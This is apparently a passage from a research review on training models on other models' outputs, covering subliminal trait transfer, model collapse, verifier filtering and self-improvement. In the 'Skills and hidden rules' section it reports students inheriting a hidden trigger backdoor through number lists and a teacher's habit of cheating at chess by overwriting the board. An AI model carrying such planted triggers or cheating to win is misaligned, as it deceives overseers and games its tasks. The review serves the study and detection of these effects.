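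In both experiments, the useful difference between the small models may have come from good supervision, because their developers had already trained them, presumably with some correct answers or human preferences. Yu and colleagues note that the Qwen3 developers distilled a very large model into smaller ones in the same family, so the difference between the 4B and 0.6B models may include skill learned from a much stronger model. A better test would use two models that had never received reliable feedback on the task, directly or through another model.

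The result is also harder to judge on tasks that no program can check. The better model in a pair may write responses that are longer or more confident as well as more accurate, and training on the difference could exaggerate all of these traits. In the experiment with bold headers, 81 was obviously too many, but excess confidence would be much harder to notice in answers that nobody can verify. Geng and colleagues suggest that people could one day train models beyond human ability by stating preferences between human-level responses, but they have not tested this.

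## What does a student inherit besides skill?

A teacher's answers reflect its tone, confidence and biases as well as its skill, and a student trained to reproduce those answers can pick up all of them. In the experiment with bold headers, anyone could see the trait in the text. A student can also pick up traits that neither people nor language models can find in the training data.

### Selecting data for a chosen trait

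Shimabucoro and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, trained students on different teachers' responses and measured traits such as response length, variety of vocabulary, toxicity and social bias. These traits shifted differently depending on the teacher, even when the prompts seemed neutral. The researchers then steered the shift on purpose by sampling several responses to each prompt, scoring them for a trait such as low toxicity, and training the student on the best-scoring ones. This works for any trait a program can score.

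Selection can also give a student a trait that readers cannot see in the selected data. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a different group from the one behind Direct-OPD, tested a method of this kind that Aden-Ali and colleagues had introduced. It starts from an existing set of preference pairs, each with a prompt *p*, a preferred response *r*<sup>+</sup> and a rejected response *r*<sup>−</sup>. The researchers compute the probability π that a model gives to each response, with and without a system prompt *s*, which is a standing instruction such as "You really love owls." They score each pair by how much the instruction raises the model's preference for *r*<sup>+</sup>:

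$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

If the preferred response is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and three times as likely with it, *w* is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. Students trained only on the highest-scoring pairs could end up mentioning owls more often in their stories, even though the pairs came from ordinary datasets.

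### A preference carried by numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) had already found that a student can inherit a teacher's preference from data that doesn't mention it, which they call subliminal learning. They tell a teacher in its system prompt that it loves owls, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a student on the rest without showing it the system prompt. The student then names owls as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

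In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model named cats in 9.5% of its answers before training and 39.0% after training on 10,000 lists from a teacher prompted to love cats. With the same settings, the share naming owls rose only from 1.3% to 10.9%. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

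*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal, so it depends on their order and not just on which numbers appear most often.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced the effect to the model's internal state, the long list of values it computes at each token. A system prompt about cats shifts this state in roughly the same direction whatever the teacher is writing. Such a fixed shift is called a steering vector, because adding it to a model's state changes the model's behaviour. Adding the vector to a teacher without the system prompt produced data that carried the trait, and removing it from a teacher with the prompt eliminated nearly all of the effect. The student's own state shifted in a similar direction during training, and undoing that shift removed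 more than half of the trait.

This suggests how training on numbers can pass on a preference. The shift toward cats slightly changes the probabilities of digits as a side effect. A student can match those digits by reproducing the shift, which also gives it the preference. The explanation also helps predict which preferences students will acquire. Across 16 animals, students tended to acquire the preferences whose vectors had the strongest effect on an untrained model. Four of the vectors had no effect, and students did not acquire those preferences.

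A student may inherit the subject of its teacher's preference more than the preference itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) prompted some teachers to hate cats. Students of these teachers named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). The result was different for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher's prompt said to love it but in only 3% when it said to hate it.

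### Why a shared starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists mostly fail to transfer a trait when the student and teacher come from different base models. They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) summarizes it, the theorem assumes that the teacher and student start from identical weights and that each takes one small training step.

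Suppose the teacher's step changes its weights by Δ<sub>T</sub>, in the direction that most reduces some loss, such as a penalty for not naming owls. Its output on an input *x* then changes by about *J*(*x*)Δ<sub>T</sub>, where the matrix *J*(*x*) records how fast each output changes with each weight. The student takes one step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs. With a step size of η, its weights change by

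$$\Delta_S = \eta \,\operatorname{average}\big[J(x)^{\top} J(x)\big]\,\Delta_T$$

and the overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta \,\operatorname{average}\,\|J(x)\,\Delta_T\|^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change. It moves partly along that change whenever the change affects the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. When it does, a small enough step also reduces the student's loss on the teacher's original task, even if the training inputs are unrelated to that task.

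For example, suppose a model has two weights, and its output on number prompts is the first weight plus twice the second. Training on owls raises the teacher's first weight by 0.1, so its output on number prompts also rises by 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the student raises its first weight by 0.01 and its second by 0.02. Most of this change is unrelated to owls, but the first weight has moved in the same direction as the teacher's. In a model with different starting weights, the first weight might control something else.

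Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, in an experiment that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few spare ones. Training the teacher on digits also changes its spare outputs, because all the outputs depend on the same earlier layers. A student that starts with the same weights as the teacher, and trains only to match the spare outputs on images of random noise, learns to classify digits without seeing any during training.

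The theorem covers a single step, but real training takes many, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* points out that later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the alignment in the digit experiment and found that it stayed weakly positive throughout training. Liminal training, a method meant to prevent the transfer, weakened the alignment but didn't stop the student from learning.

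A student can also pick up traits without training on any of the other model's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a student on its own outputs, using scores from a judge model with a hidden preference. The student picked up the preference, but the paper detected no transfer when the judge was built on a different model.

Number lists have a much weaker effect on a student whose base model differs from the teacher's, but they may still have some. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million lists from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named them in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

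### The dispute over low-rank training

Most of the experiments on open models used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the model's weights and training only a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, limits how many independent ways the weights can change. At rank 8, a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million.

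Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). In their experiments, the preference for cats peaked at 39.0% at rank 8, compared with 10.7% at rank 2 and 1.2% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no subliminal learning with full fine-tuning.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a student on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt, but in 0.9% with the default Qwen prompt. In other students, applying the LoRA adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect.

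Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank, and it was too low for the lowest ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 lists, though in a similar test with dogs it needed a million.

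Other limits on the student strengthened the effect. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student acquired no preference for cats, but adding a penalty on large weights raised its preference to about 80%. Feng and colleagues suggest that such limits make the student less likely to memorise individual lists and more likely to learn one simple change that accounts for all of them. More lists have the same effect because memorising each new one takes more capacity. At high ranks, training 40 times on the same 10,000 lists worked less well than training twice on 25,800 different ones.

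Penalties had the opposite effect in the experiments with noisy teachers, where they helped the student leave out its teacher's mistakes. A penalty that discourages complicated solutions can favour learning the trait because a system prompt changes all of the teacher's output consistently, whereas random mistakes follow no simple pattern.

The reply shows that the effect doesn't require LoRA, but it may exaggerate how often the effect would appear in practice. Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate at which each student expressed the trait most strongly. When they instead chose the rate at which the student best predicted new number lists, which is closer to what a developer would do, preferences for cats and dolphins still passed to the student at low ranks, but those for owls and dogs hardly did. They also tested students with the same system prompt as in training, so their results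 don't contradict the finding that a different prompt can suppress the trait.

None of this explains the strong results with OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose whether its fine-tuning service uses LoRA or another method, or what learning rates and penalties it applies. Outside researchers also cannot train the same models another way for comparison, so they cannot tell whether the training method or the models themselves make the effect more consistent.

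### Skills and hidden rules

A favourite animal is a simple trait that a short instruction can produce. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complex behaviour could also pass through unrelated data. They removed words about counting and spelling from the data in the letter-counting experiment, and the number lists contained only numbers.

| What the teacher does | Student's training data | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
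|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answers in French if the question contains a female name | 90,000 number lists | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat at chess | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly always |

In a control for letter counting, students trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at about 27%. The chess students played against a program that they could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board. The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The students never answered in French when a question contained a male name or no name, so they had learned the condition as well as the behaviour.

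Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill that no model could have learned in pretraining, predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it and then explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's token probabilities for word lists and answers to ordinary instructions explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. A student trained on the text alone learned to reply with four whole numbers, but its predictions were no better than always guessing the average.

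The difference from letter counting fits the distinction between eliciting an ability and teaching a new one. The student could already count letters to some extent, and ordinary text was enough to improve that ability, while the new skill required much richer data. The French and chess results in the table also came from token probabilities. In a separate test, the student learned the French rule from text alone, but more weakly and only with 4.5 million number lists.

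The design of these experiments favours transfer, because the researchers built the teachers for one purpose and tried settings that strengthened the effect. Here too, it mattered whether the teacher and student shared a base model. A student built on Nemotron, another company's model, scored 9.8% at letter counting before training on the Qwen teacher's answers and 9.5% afterward, although direct training on the task raised its score to 80.9%.

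### Calibration, fairness, robustness and privacy

A student can surpass a weak teacher in accuracy and still inherit its unreliable confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a limit on how far a student's calibration can differ from its teacher's. For questions with two possible answers, it is

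$$|\text{student's calibration error} - \text{teacher's calibration error}| \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$$

where *d* is the average KL divergence between their predictions. If *d* is 0.02, the limit is 0.14, so a teacher whose confidence is off by 10 percentage points on average could have a student that is off by as much as 24.

The theorem must need some further condition, because a simple example contradicts it. Suppose a teacher gives "yes" a 50% probability on every question, and "yes" is correct half the time, so the teacher is perfectly calibrated. A student that gives "yes" 51% when "yes" is correct and 49% when it isn't barely differs from the teacher, so the theorem limits the student's calibration error to about 0.014. But the student's preferred answer is always right and its confidence is only 51%, so its calibration error is 0.49. A student that becomes more accurate while copying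 its teacher's confidence could be underconfident in the same way, but to a lesser degree.

Yao and colleagues also trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to predict which of two replies people would judge more harmless. Stronger teachers produced more accurate students, but the students' calibration error first fell and then rose as the teachers got stronger, so the most accurate student wasn't the best calibrated. Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors.

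Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Trust*, studied other properties using Pythia models. They trained weak teachers with extra loss terms or procedures that encouraged fairness, robustness or privacy, then trained strong students on the teachers' labels, with and without the same measures. Fairness meant making positive predictions at the same rate for two groups. Robustness meant staying accurate on texts altered to mislead the model or written in an unfamiliar style.

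Fairness and robustness improved most consistently when the researchers applied the measures to both the teacher and the student. For fairness, this is possibly because equalising the predictions can push some of the teacher's labels away from the correct answers. A student that corrects its teacher's mistakes might undo those changes too, unless its own training also rewards fairness.

The teacher's privacy protection did not carry over to the students. The researchers trained the teacher with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. This protects the teacher's training records, but the student trains on different texts and could memorise those. To protect those texts as well, a developer has to apply differential privacy when training the student.

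### Passing on the skill alone

Developers can reduce traits that are visible in the text by scoring the training examples and selecting among them, but a filter catches only what its score measures. Draganov and colleagues prompted a teacher to favour Catholicism and had it answer ordinary instructions. They removed answers that mentioned the religion and used a language model to look for subtler signs, but the preference still passed to students.

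Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the remaining answers contained words such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". They had the teacher write new answers and filtered them with a different language model. Students trained on these answers named Catholicism about half as often, so better filtering reduced the trait but did not remove it. Draganov and colleagues also found that such data can pass a preference from one model family to another. Switching to a teacher from another family is therefore a much better defence against traits hidden in numbers than in ordinary prose.

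Some newer checks look for the trait without relying on a person to spot it in the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for a system prompt that would make the training data more probable. Its method recovered an instruction to be "passionately in love with" owls from a set of number lists. An older method produced a prompt about "Bumblebee like birds", and another found only a generic instruction to be helpful. Amjith and colleagues inspected the students instead. They converted the changes in each student's weights into the words those changes favoured, and identified the hidden trait in nearly every student.

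Developers can also test the student's behaviour, but they may miss a trait if they ask only about the one they expect. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in everyday answers. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's favourite colour sometimes raised the student's preference for a different colour more than its preference for the teacher's favourite. Developers can check which changes came from the teacher by training a comparison student on the same prompts, with answers from a model that lacks the suspected trait. Both students need the same learning rate, rank and amount of data as the final model, because the same data can have almost no effect under some settings and a strong effect under others.

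## What happens when models train on model output round after round?

A model trained on another model's output can generate training data for the next model, which then learns the earlier model's errors along with its skills. Developers do this on purpose when they have a model write its own training data, and by accident when they collect text from a web that already contains model output. Repeating the process can ruin a model or improve it, depending mostly on whether new information enters between rounds.

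The simplest case needs no language model. Take 100 measurements from a normal distribution, fit a normal distribution to them, draw 100 new numbers from the fit, and repeat. The standard fit chooses the mean and variance that make the data most probable. It slightly underestimates the variance, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean instead of the true one. With *n* samples, the expected variance shrinks each round by a factor of

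$$\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{99}{100} = 0.99$$

After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of the original. The mean also drifts, because each fitted mean differs from the previous one by about a tenth of a standard deviation and later fits don't correct the error.

Correcting the underestimate doesn't solve the problem. The expected variance then stays constant, but the actual variance still rises in some rounds and falls in others. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original variance. In most runs the variance shrinks, while in a few it grows enough to keep the average constant. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that with corrected estimates and a fixed sample size, the variance converges to zero with probability 1.

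The degeneration of models trained on model output round after round is called model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses rare events. A phrase that appears in 1% of texts has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 random ones, and if the next model learns only from those 100, it may never produce the phrase. In the late stage, the model's output varies little and barely resembles the original data. Small samples are the main cause, but a model that cannot represent the data, or a training procedure that fits the data badly, adds errors too.

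Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model output with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, fine-tuned the next copy on those continuations, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text with none of the original data raised later models' perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, the increase was minor.

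Even the worst of these models did better than the model before fine-tuning, so "collapse" is a strong word for the result. The researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random. Beam search reduces variety by itself, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss came from repeated training.

### Keeping the old data

In the experiment with 100 numbers, each round's new data replaces all the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that replacing data this way leads toward collapse, but found that adding each round's synthetic data to the original data avoids it. This held across a range of model sizes and architectures.

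The normal distribution shows why. Suppose each round adds 100 new numbers to all the earlier ones, and for simplicity the spread stays fixed at σ². In round *k*, the new numbers make up only 1/*k* of the total, so their random error moves the mean only 1/*k* as far. The mean's expected squared error after *k* rounds is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{100}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2^2} + \frac{1}{3^2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{k^2}\right)$$

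The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the squared error is at most 64% higher than with the real data alone, however many rounds follow. If new data replaces the old data in each round instead, the sum becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., and the squared error after 100 rounds is 100 times as high as after the first.

When data accumulates across rounds, only 1% of it is real by round 100. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of model collapse, uses accumulation to argue that a fixed share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but not necessary, because the share can fall toward zero without the error growing indefinitely. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a more pessimistic result, a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

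These results are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting worse. The thermometer from the earlier example reads two degrees too high. If it supplies 0.1% of the readings, their average settles 0.002 degrees above the true temperature. More readings of the same mix won't remove this error, but it is tiny. How much such a limit matters depends on the size of the error, which the percentage of synthetic data alone doesn't determine.

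Accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that it can for sufficiently well-behaved models, but constructs other models that collapse severely even when all the old data remain. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists accumulation and a high ratio of real data among the remedies.

### Selecting what to keep

Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is

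$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.66$$

A student that reproduces this mixture is right 66% of the time, more than twice as often as its teacher. The improvement comes from the information in the verifier's judgments, which plain retraining lacks.

A second round helps only if the verifier can catch mistakes it missed in the first. If its errors are random and independent from one solution to the next, the share of correct solutions rises to about 90% after the second round and over 97% after the third. But if the verifier always misses the same kinds of mistake, the student learns in the first round to produce only the kinds of solution that pass. The verifier then accepts everything, and the share of correct solutions stays at 66%.

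Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good a verifier has to be. (They are a different team from those behind Direct-OPD and the hidden-preference experiments.) They studied a simple classifier with two possible labels and unlimited synthetic data. Let φ be the probability that the verifier keeps a correct label and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. The student becomes perfectly accurate if the teacher's error rate is below

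$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the error rate is above it. At this threshold, the verifier keeps equal numbers of correct and wrong labels. With the verifier in the example, *p*<sub>⋆</sub> is about 0.82, so a teacher that is wrong 70% of the time is good enough. Without a verifier the threshold is 0.5, and the same teacher would produce a useless student.

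The jump from 0% to 100% depends on unlimited data and on errors that behave like random noise rather than a pattern the student could learn.

Feng and colleagues then trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. Its answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. The model could produce good answers much more often than it could identify them. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%.

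New models trained on up to ten million of the original model's unfiltered answers did worse than the original, which had learned from only 200,000 correct ones. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. With verifiers that kept every good answer and some bad ones, accuracy fell in between. The new models began to beat the original at a *p*<sub>⋆</sub> of about 0.65, where the verifier kept roughly half of the bad answers. The theory predicts a turning point near 0.8, the original model's error rate, so it is only a rough guide here, but a higher *p*<sub>⋆</sub> consistently went with a better new model.

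A stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. Feng and colleagues had Llama 2 write news summaries, then trained a student on those to which a given model assigned the highest probability. Selection by Llama 2 itself produced a student that outperformed the original model. Selection by Llama 3, which writes better summaries, worked about as well as choosing at random. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 tended to select examples that were easy to learn, and that Llama 3's selections were less closely related to the quality of Llama 2's summaries.

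The best selection method ranked the generated summaries by how many words they shared with the human ones. Training on the top 12.5% beat training on all the human summaries, but this result probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers tested the trained model with the same measure.

### Where repeated filtering leads

Most of Feng and colleagues' results concern a single round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies many rounds, using linear regression. Its verifier compares each data point with an estimate of the right answer, called the verifier's knowledge centre, and accepts any point close enough to it. The verifier's bias is the difference between its knowledge centre and the truth.

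Suppose the truth is 10, the knowledge centre is 11, and a model trained on a little real data estimates 7. The model generates numbers scattered around 7. The verifier rejects more of the low ones than the high ones, so the average of the accepted numbers is above 7, and the next model's estimate moves toward 11. If every round halves the remaining distance, the estimates are:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Limit |
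|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 7 | 9 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.75 | 11 |
| Error | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The model improves for two rounds and then gets worse, but it still ends up better than it started because the verifier's bias is smaller than the model's original error. A model that started at 10.5 would get worse from the first round.

Yi and colleagues prove that the estimate θ<sub>k</sub> approaches the knowledge centre θ<sub>c</sub> in this way. If the number of accepted samples grows without limit, random error disappears and what remains is roughly

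$$\text{average}\,\|\theta_k - \theta_c\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \rho^{2k}\,\text{average}\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_c\|^2$$

where ρ is below 1, and was 0.5 in the example. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster but doesn't change where it ends up. The real data that the first model learned from eventually have no influence at all.

In the short term, filtering helps by reducing variance. The first model's estimate depends on the few real examples it was trained on, and the verifier discards the outputs furthest from its own estimate. The student improves as long as the reduction in variance outweighs the bias the verifier adds. Even an unbiased verifier and unlimited synthetic data can't remove all the error in one round, because the accepted samples still depend partly on the model that generated them.

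Yi and colleagues tried this with a model that generates images of handwritten digits. The first model trained on 500 real images, and in each of 40 rounds the next model trained on the 10% of generated images that a verifier rated most realistic. The best model reached a Fréchet inception distance of 21.17 (lower is better), against 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, image quality deteriorated severely. But the verifier had learned from all 60,000 real images, so much of the improvement came from data that the generator had never seen. When the verifier had learned from fewer images, the generator stopped improving earlier and in some cases got worse.

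Retraining a small news-summarising language model on filtered output raised its score for several rounds before the score levelled off. With unfiltered output, the score fluctuated around its starting value for all 15 rounds, so retraining on unfiltered output doesn't always cause visible damage over a short run.

### When the model checks its own work

In self-improvement, one model is both teacher and student, and usually the verifier too. It writes several solutions, judges them, and trains on those it accepts. This can work only if it is better at recognising good solutions than at writing them.

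Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage by the generation–verification gap, which is the accuracy of the solutions a model accepts minus the accuracy of all its solutions. In the example with 30% correct solutions, the gap is 36 points. The gap measures what the model's own judgment adds before any training, but accuracy after training can rise for other reasons. In their experiments, two models gained more from the first round than their gaps could explain, because training had also taught them to put answers in the required format.

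They measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 solutions per problem. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models had no gap on mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. The relative gap, which is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, rose with pretraining compute. In one comparison, Qwen2-72B had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when three methods of checking were used separately, and 3.65 points when only solutions that passed all three were accepted.

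The gap also depends on the task. Qwen2-72B answered 41.5% of trivia questions correctly, but its gap was under 0.3 points. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. On 4 × 4 Sudoku, the same model solved 8.8% of puzzles and had a gap of 17 points. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, but the 7B model still had no gap. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models had seen people check mathematics but not Sudoku during pretraining, and couldn't reason well enough to check a Sudoku without examples.

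Repeating the process soon stopped helping. With Qwen1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and no more slowly for larger models. When the 7B model judged solutions by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap was nearly gone after one round. The remaining mistakes are presumably the ones the model accepts every time, as in the example where the share of correct solutions stayed at 66%.

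The models' answers also became less varied. They solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but fewer when given many. If a model finds the right answer to a hard problem once in 50 attempts and rejects it because it looks unusual, training makes that answer even rarer. This resembles the early stage of model collapse, although the model's average accuracy rises.

### Making the likeliest answer likelier

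A model can't gain new information from its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that it can still improve by making better use of the information it already has, which they call sharpening. A sharpened model gives most of its probability to the responses that score highest under the original model. In their main version, the score is the probability the original model assigns to the whole response.

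A model can miss its most likely response because it chooses one token at a time. Suppose it starts with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. After "A" it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each full response has a probability of 20%. After "B" it continues the same way 90% of the time, which gives that response a probability of 36%. Choosing the most likely token at each step therefore leads to a response starting with "A", even though the most likely response starts with "B".

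Reinforcement learning can sharpen a model if the reward is the log-probability of each response under the original model. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible result is

$$\pi_{\text{sharpened}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

If β is 1, this squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 40% and each of six wrong answers 10%. Squaring gives 0.16 for the right answer and 0.06 for the wrong ones together, so the right answer rises to 73%. If a single wrong answer has the whole remaining 60% instead, the right answer falls to 31%. Sharpening therefore helps when a model's mistakes are spread over many answers and hurts when it keeps making the same one.

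A simpler method is to sample *N* responses to each prompt and fine-tune the model on the most probable one. This works only if the best response is likely enough to appear among the samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the average of one divided by the best response's probability. They also show that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this growth for some types of model.

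They tested one round of the sampling method with 50 responses per prompt. These are the relative improvements in accuracy over the original model when it chose the likeliest token at each step:

| Model | Task | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | Logic questions | 12.5% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because Huang and colleagues chose combinations that had looked promising without training, and report the best version of each model from its training run. In other cases, choosing the most probable of many responses lowered accuracy, either because the model was poor at the task or because short responses tend to be more probable and leave out useful reasoning. Choosing the most common final answer generally worked better.

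Sharpening clearly failed in the eigenvalue experiment. The candidate to which the transformer assigned the highest probability was slightly worse than its ordinary answer, although the 50 candidates included far better ones. Llama 2 did improve by selecting its own summaries, but it also had news articles that were not in its original training set, and new inputs like these can add information even when the model writes all the outputs.

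### How many samples to use in each round

Developers often use the same number of accepted samples in every round. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, show that starting with a small number and increasing it works better. Precision matters most in the last round, because later rounds partly correct the random errors of earlier ones, but no round follows the last to correct its errors.

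In their simplest case, a model generates numbers from a normal distribution with variance σ², and a reward favours numbers near zero. The constant κ sets how quickly the reward falls off with distance. Filtering divides the model's distance from zero by 1 + σ²/κ² each round, and the best number of accepted samples grows by the same factor:

$$n_t \propto \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}\right)^t$$

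If σ equals κ, each round halves the distance, and the number of samples should double each round. With a budget of 31,000 samples over five rounds, the best plan uses 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000. By Yang and colleagues' formula, this leaves about 44% less random variance at the end than using 6,200 samples in every round.

For more general models, the paper proves that using a constant number of samples per round has at least a one-in-four chance of keeping the model a fixed margin below the best reward, however many rounds follow. If the number grows over the rounds, the model can get as close to the best reward as desired, with high probability. The proof requires a reward that favors better outputs, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a model trained with a biased verifier ends up with the verifier's bias.

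They also trained Llama 3 8B on its own solutions to grade-school math problems at three levels of difficulty, using only those with correct final answers. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, for the largest constant and linear schedules they tried and for a schedule that doubled the number of solutions each round.

| Accepted solutions per round | Standard | Harder | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
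| No training | 55.6 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| Constant | 64.0 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Growing linearly | 64.2 | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| Doubling | 65.7 | 47.3 | 20.7 |

Doubling did best at every level, but its advantage was large only on the harder problems. Yang and colleagues also selected this doubling schedule from several. A second experiment, on removing noise from images, did not include doubling, but schedules that grew by 5% or 10% a round did about as well as the best linear ones. The evidence for increasing the number of samples is therefore stronger than for any particular rate of increase.

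### Training without human data

A model can learn without any human examples when a program can create problems and check the answers. The eigenvalue experiment is a small example, since a computer generated the matrices and calculated the correct answers. Feng and colleagues also cite work by Trinh and colleagues (2024), in which a program verified solutions to olympiad geometry problems by applying the rules of logic.

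In self-play, the model also acts as its own opponent or sets its own problems. It can keep learning as long as something outside it, such as the rules of a game or a program that runs its code, determines which attempts succeed. A model that also evaluates its own answers is in the same situation as Song and colleagues' models, whose gaps disappeared within three rounds.

The problems also have to be the right difficulty. Song and colleagues point out that selection has no effect unless a model's responses vary in quality. A model that generates its own problems therefore has to make them harder as it improves, but not so hard that it never succeeds.

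### Models that do research on their successors

Models can also affect their successors by doing research, such as writing training code or designing experiments. The AI agents in Wen and colleagues' study did this by searching for better ways to train on weak labels. The limits on retraining don't apply directly to research, because an experiment can produce information that no model had before. Whether the process could sustain itself depends on how much each improvement helps to produce the next one. If each generation's gain is 70% of the previous one, the total can't exceed about 3.3 times the first gain, but if the gains don't shrink, the total grows without limit. Success in a small experiment is weak evidence that the gains won't shrink, since the method Wen and colleagues tried on Claude Sonnet 4 made no detectable difference.

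## Can weak supervisors oversee models more capable than themselves?

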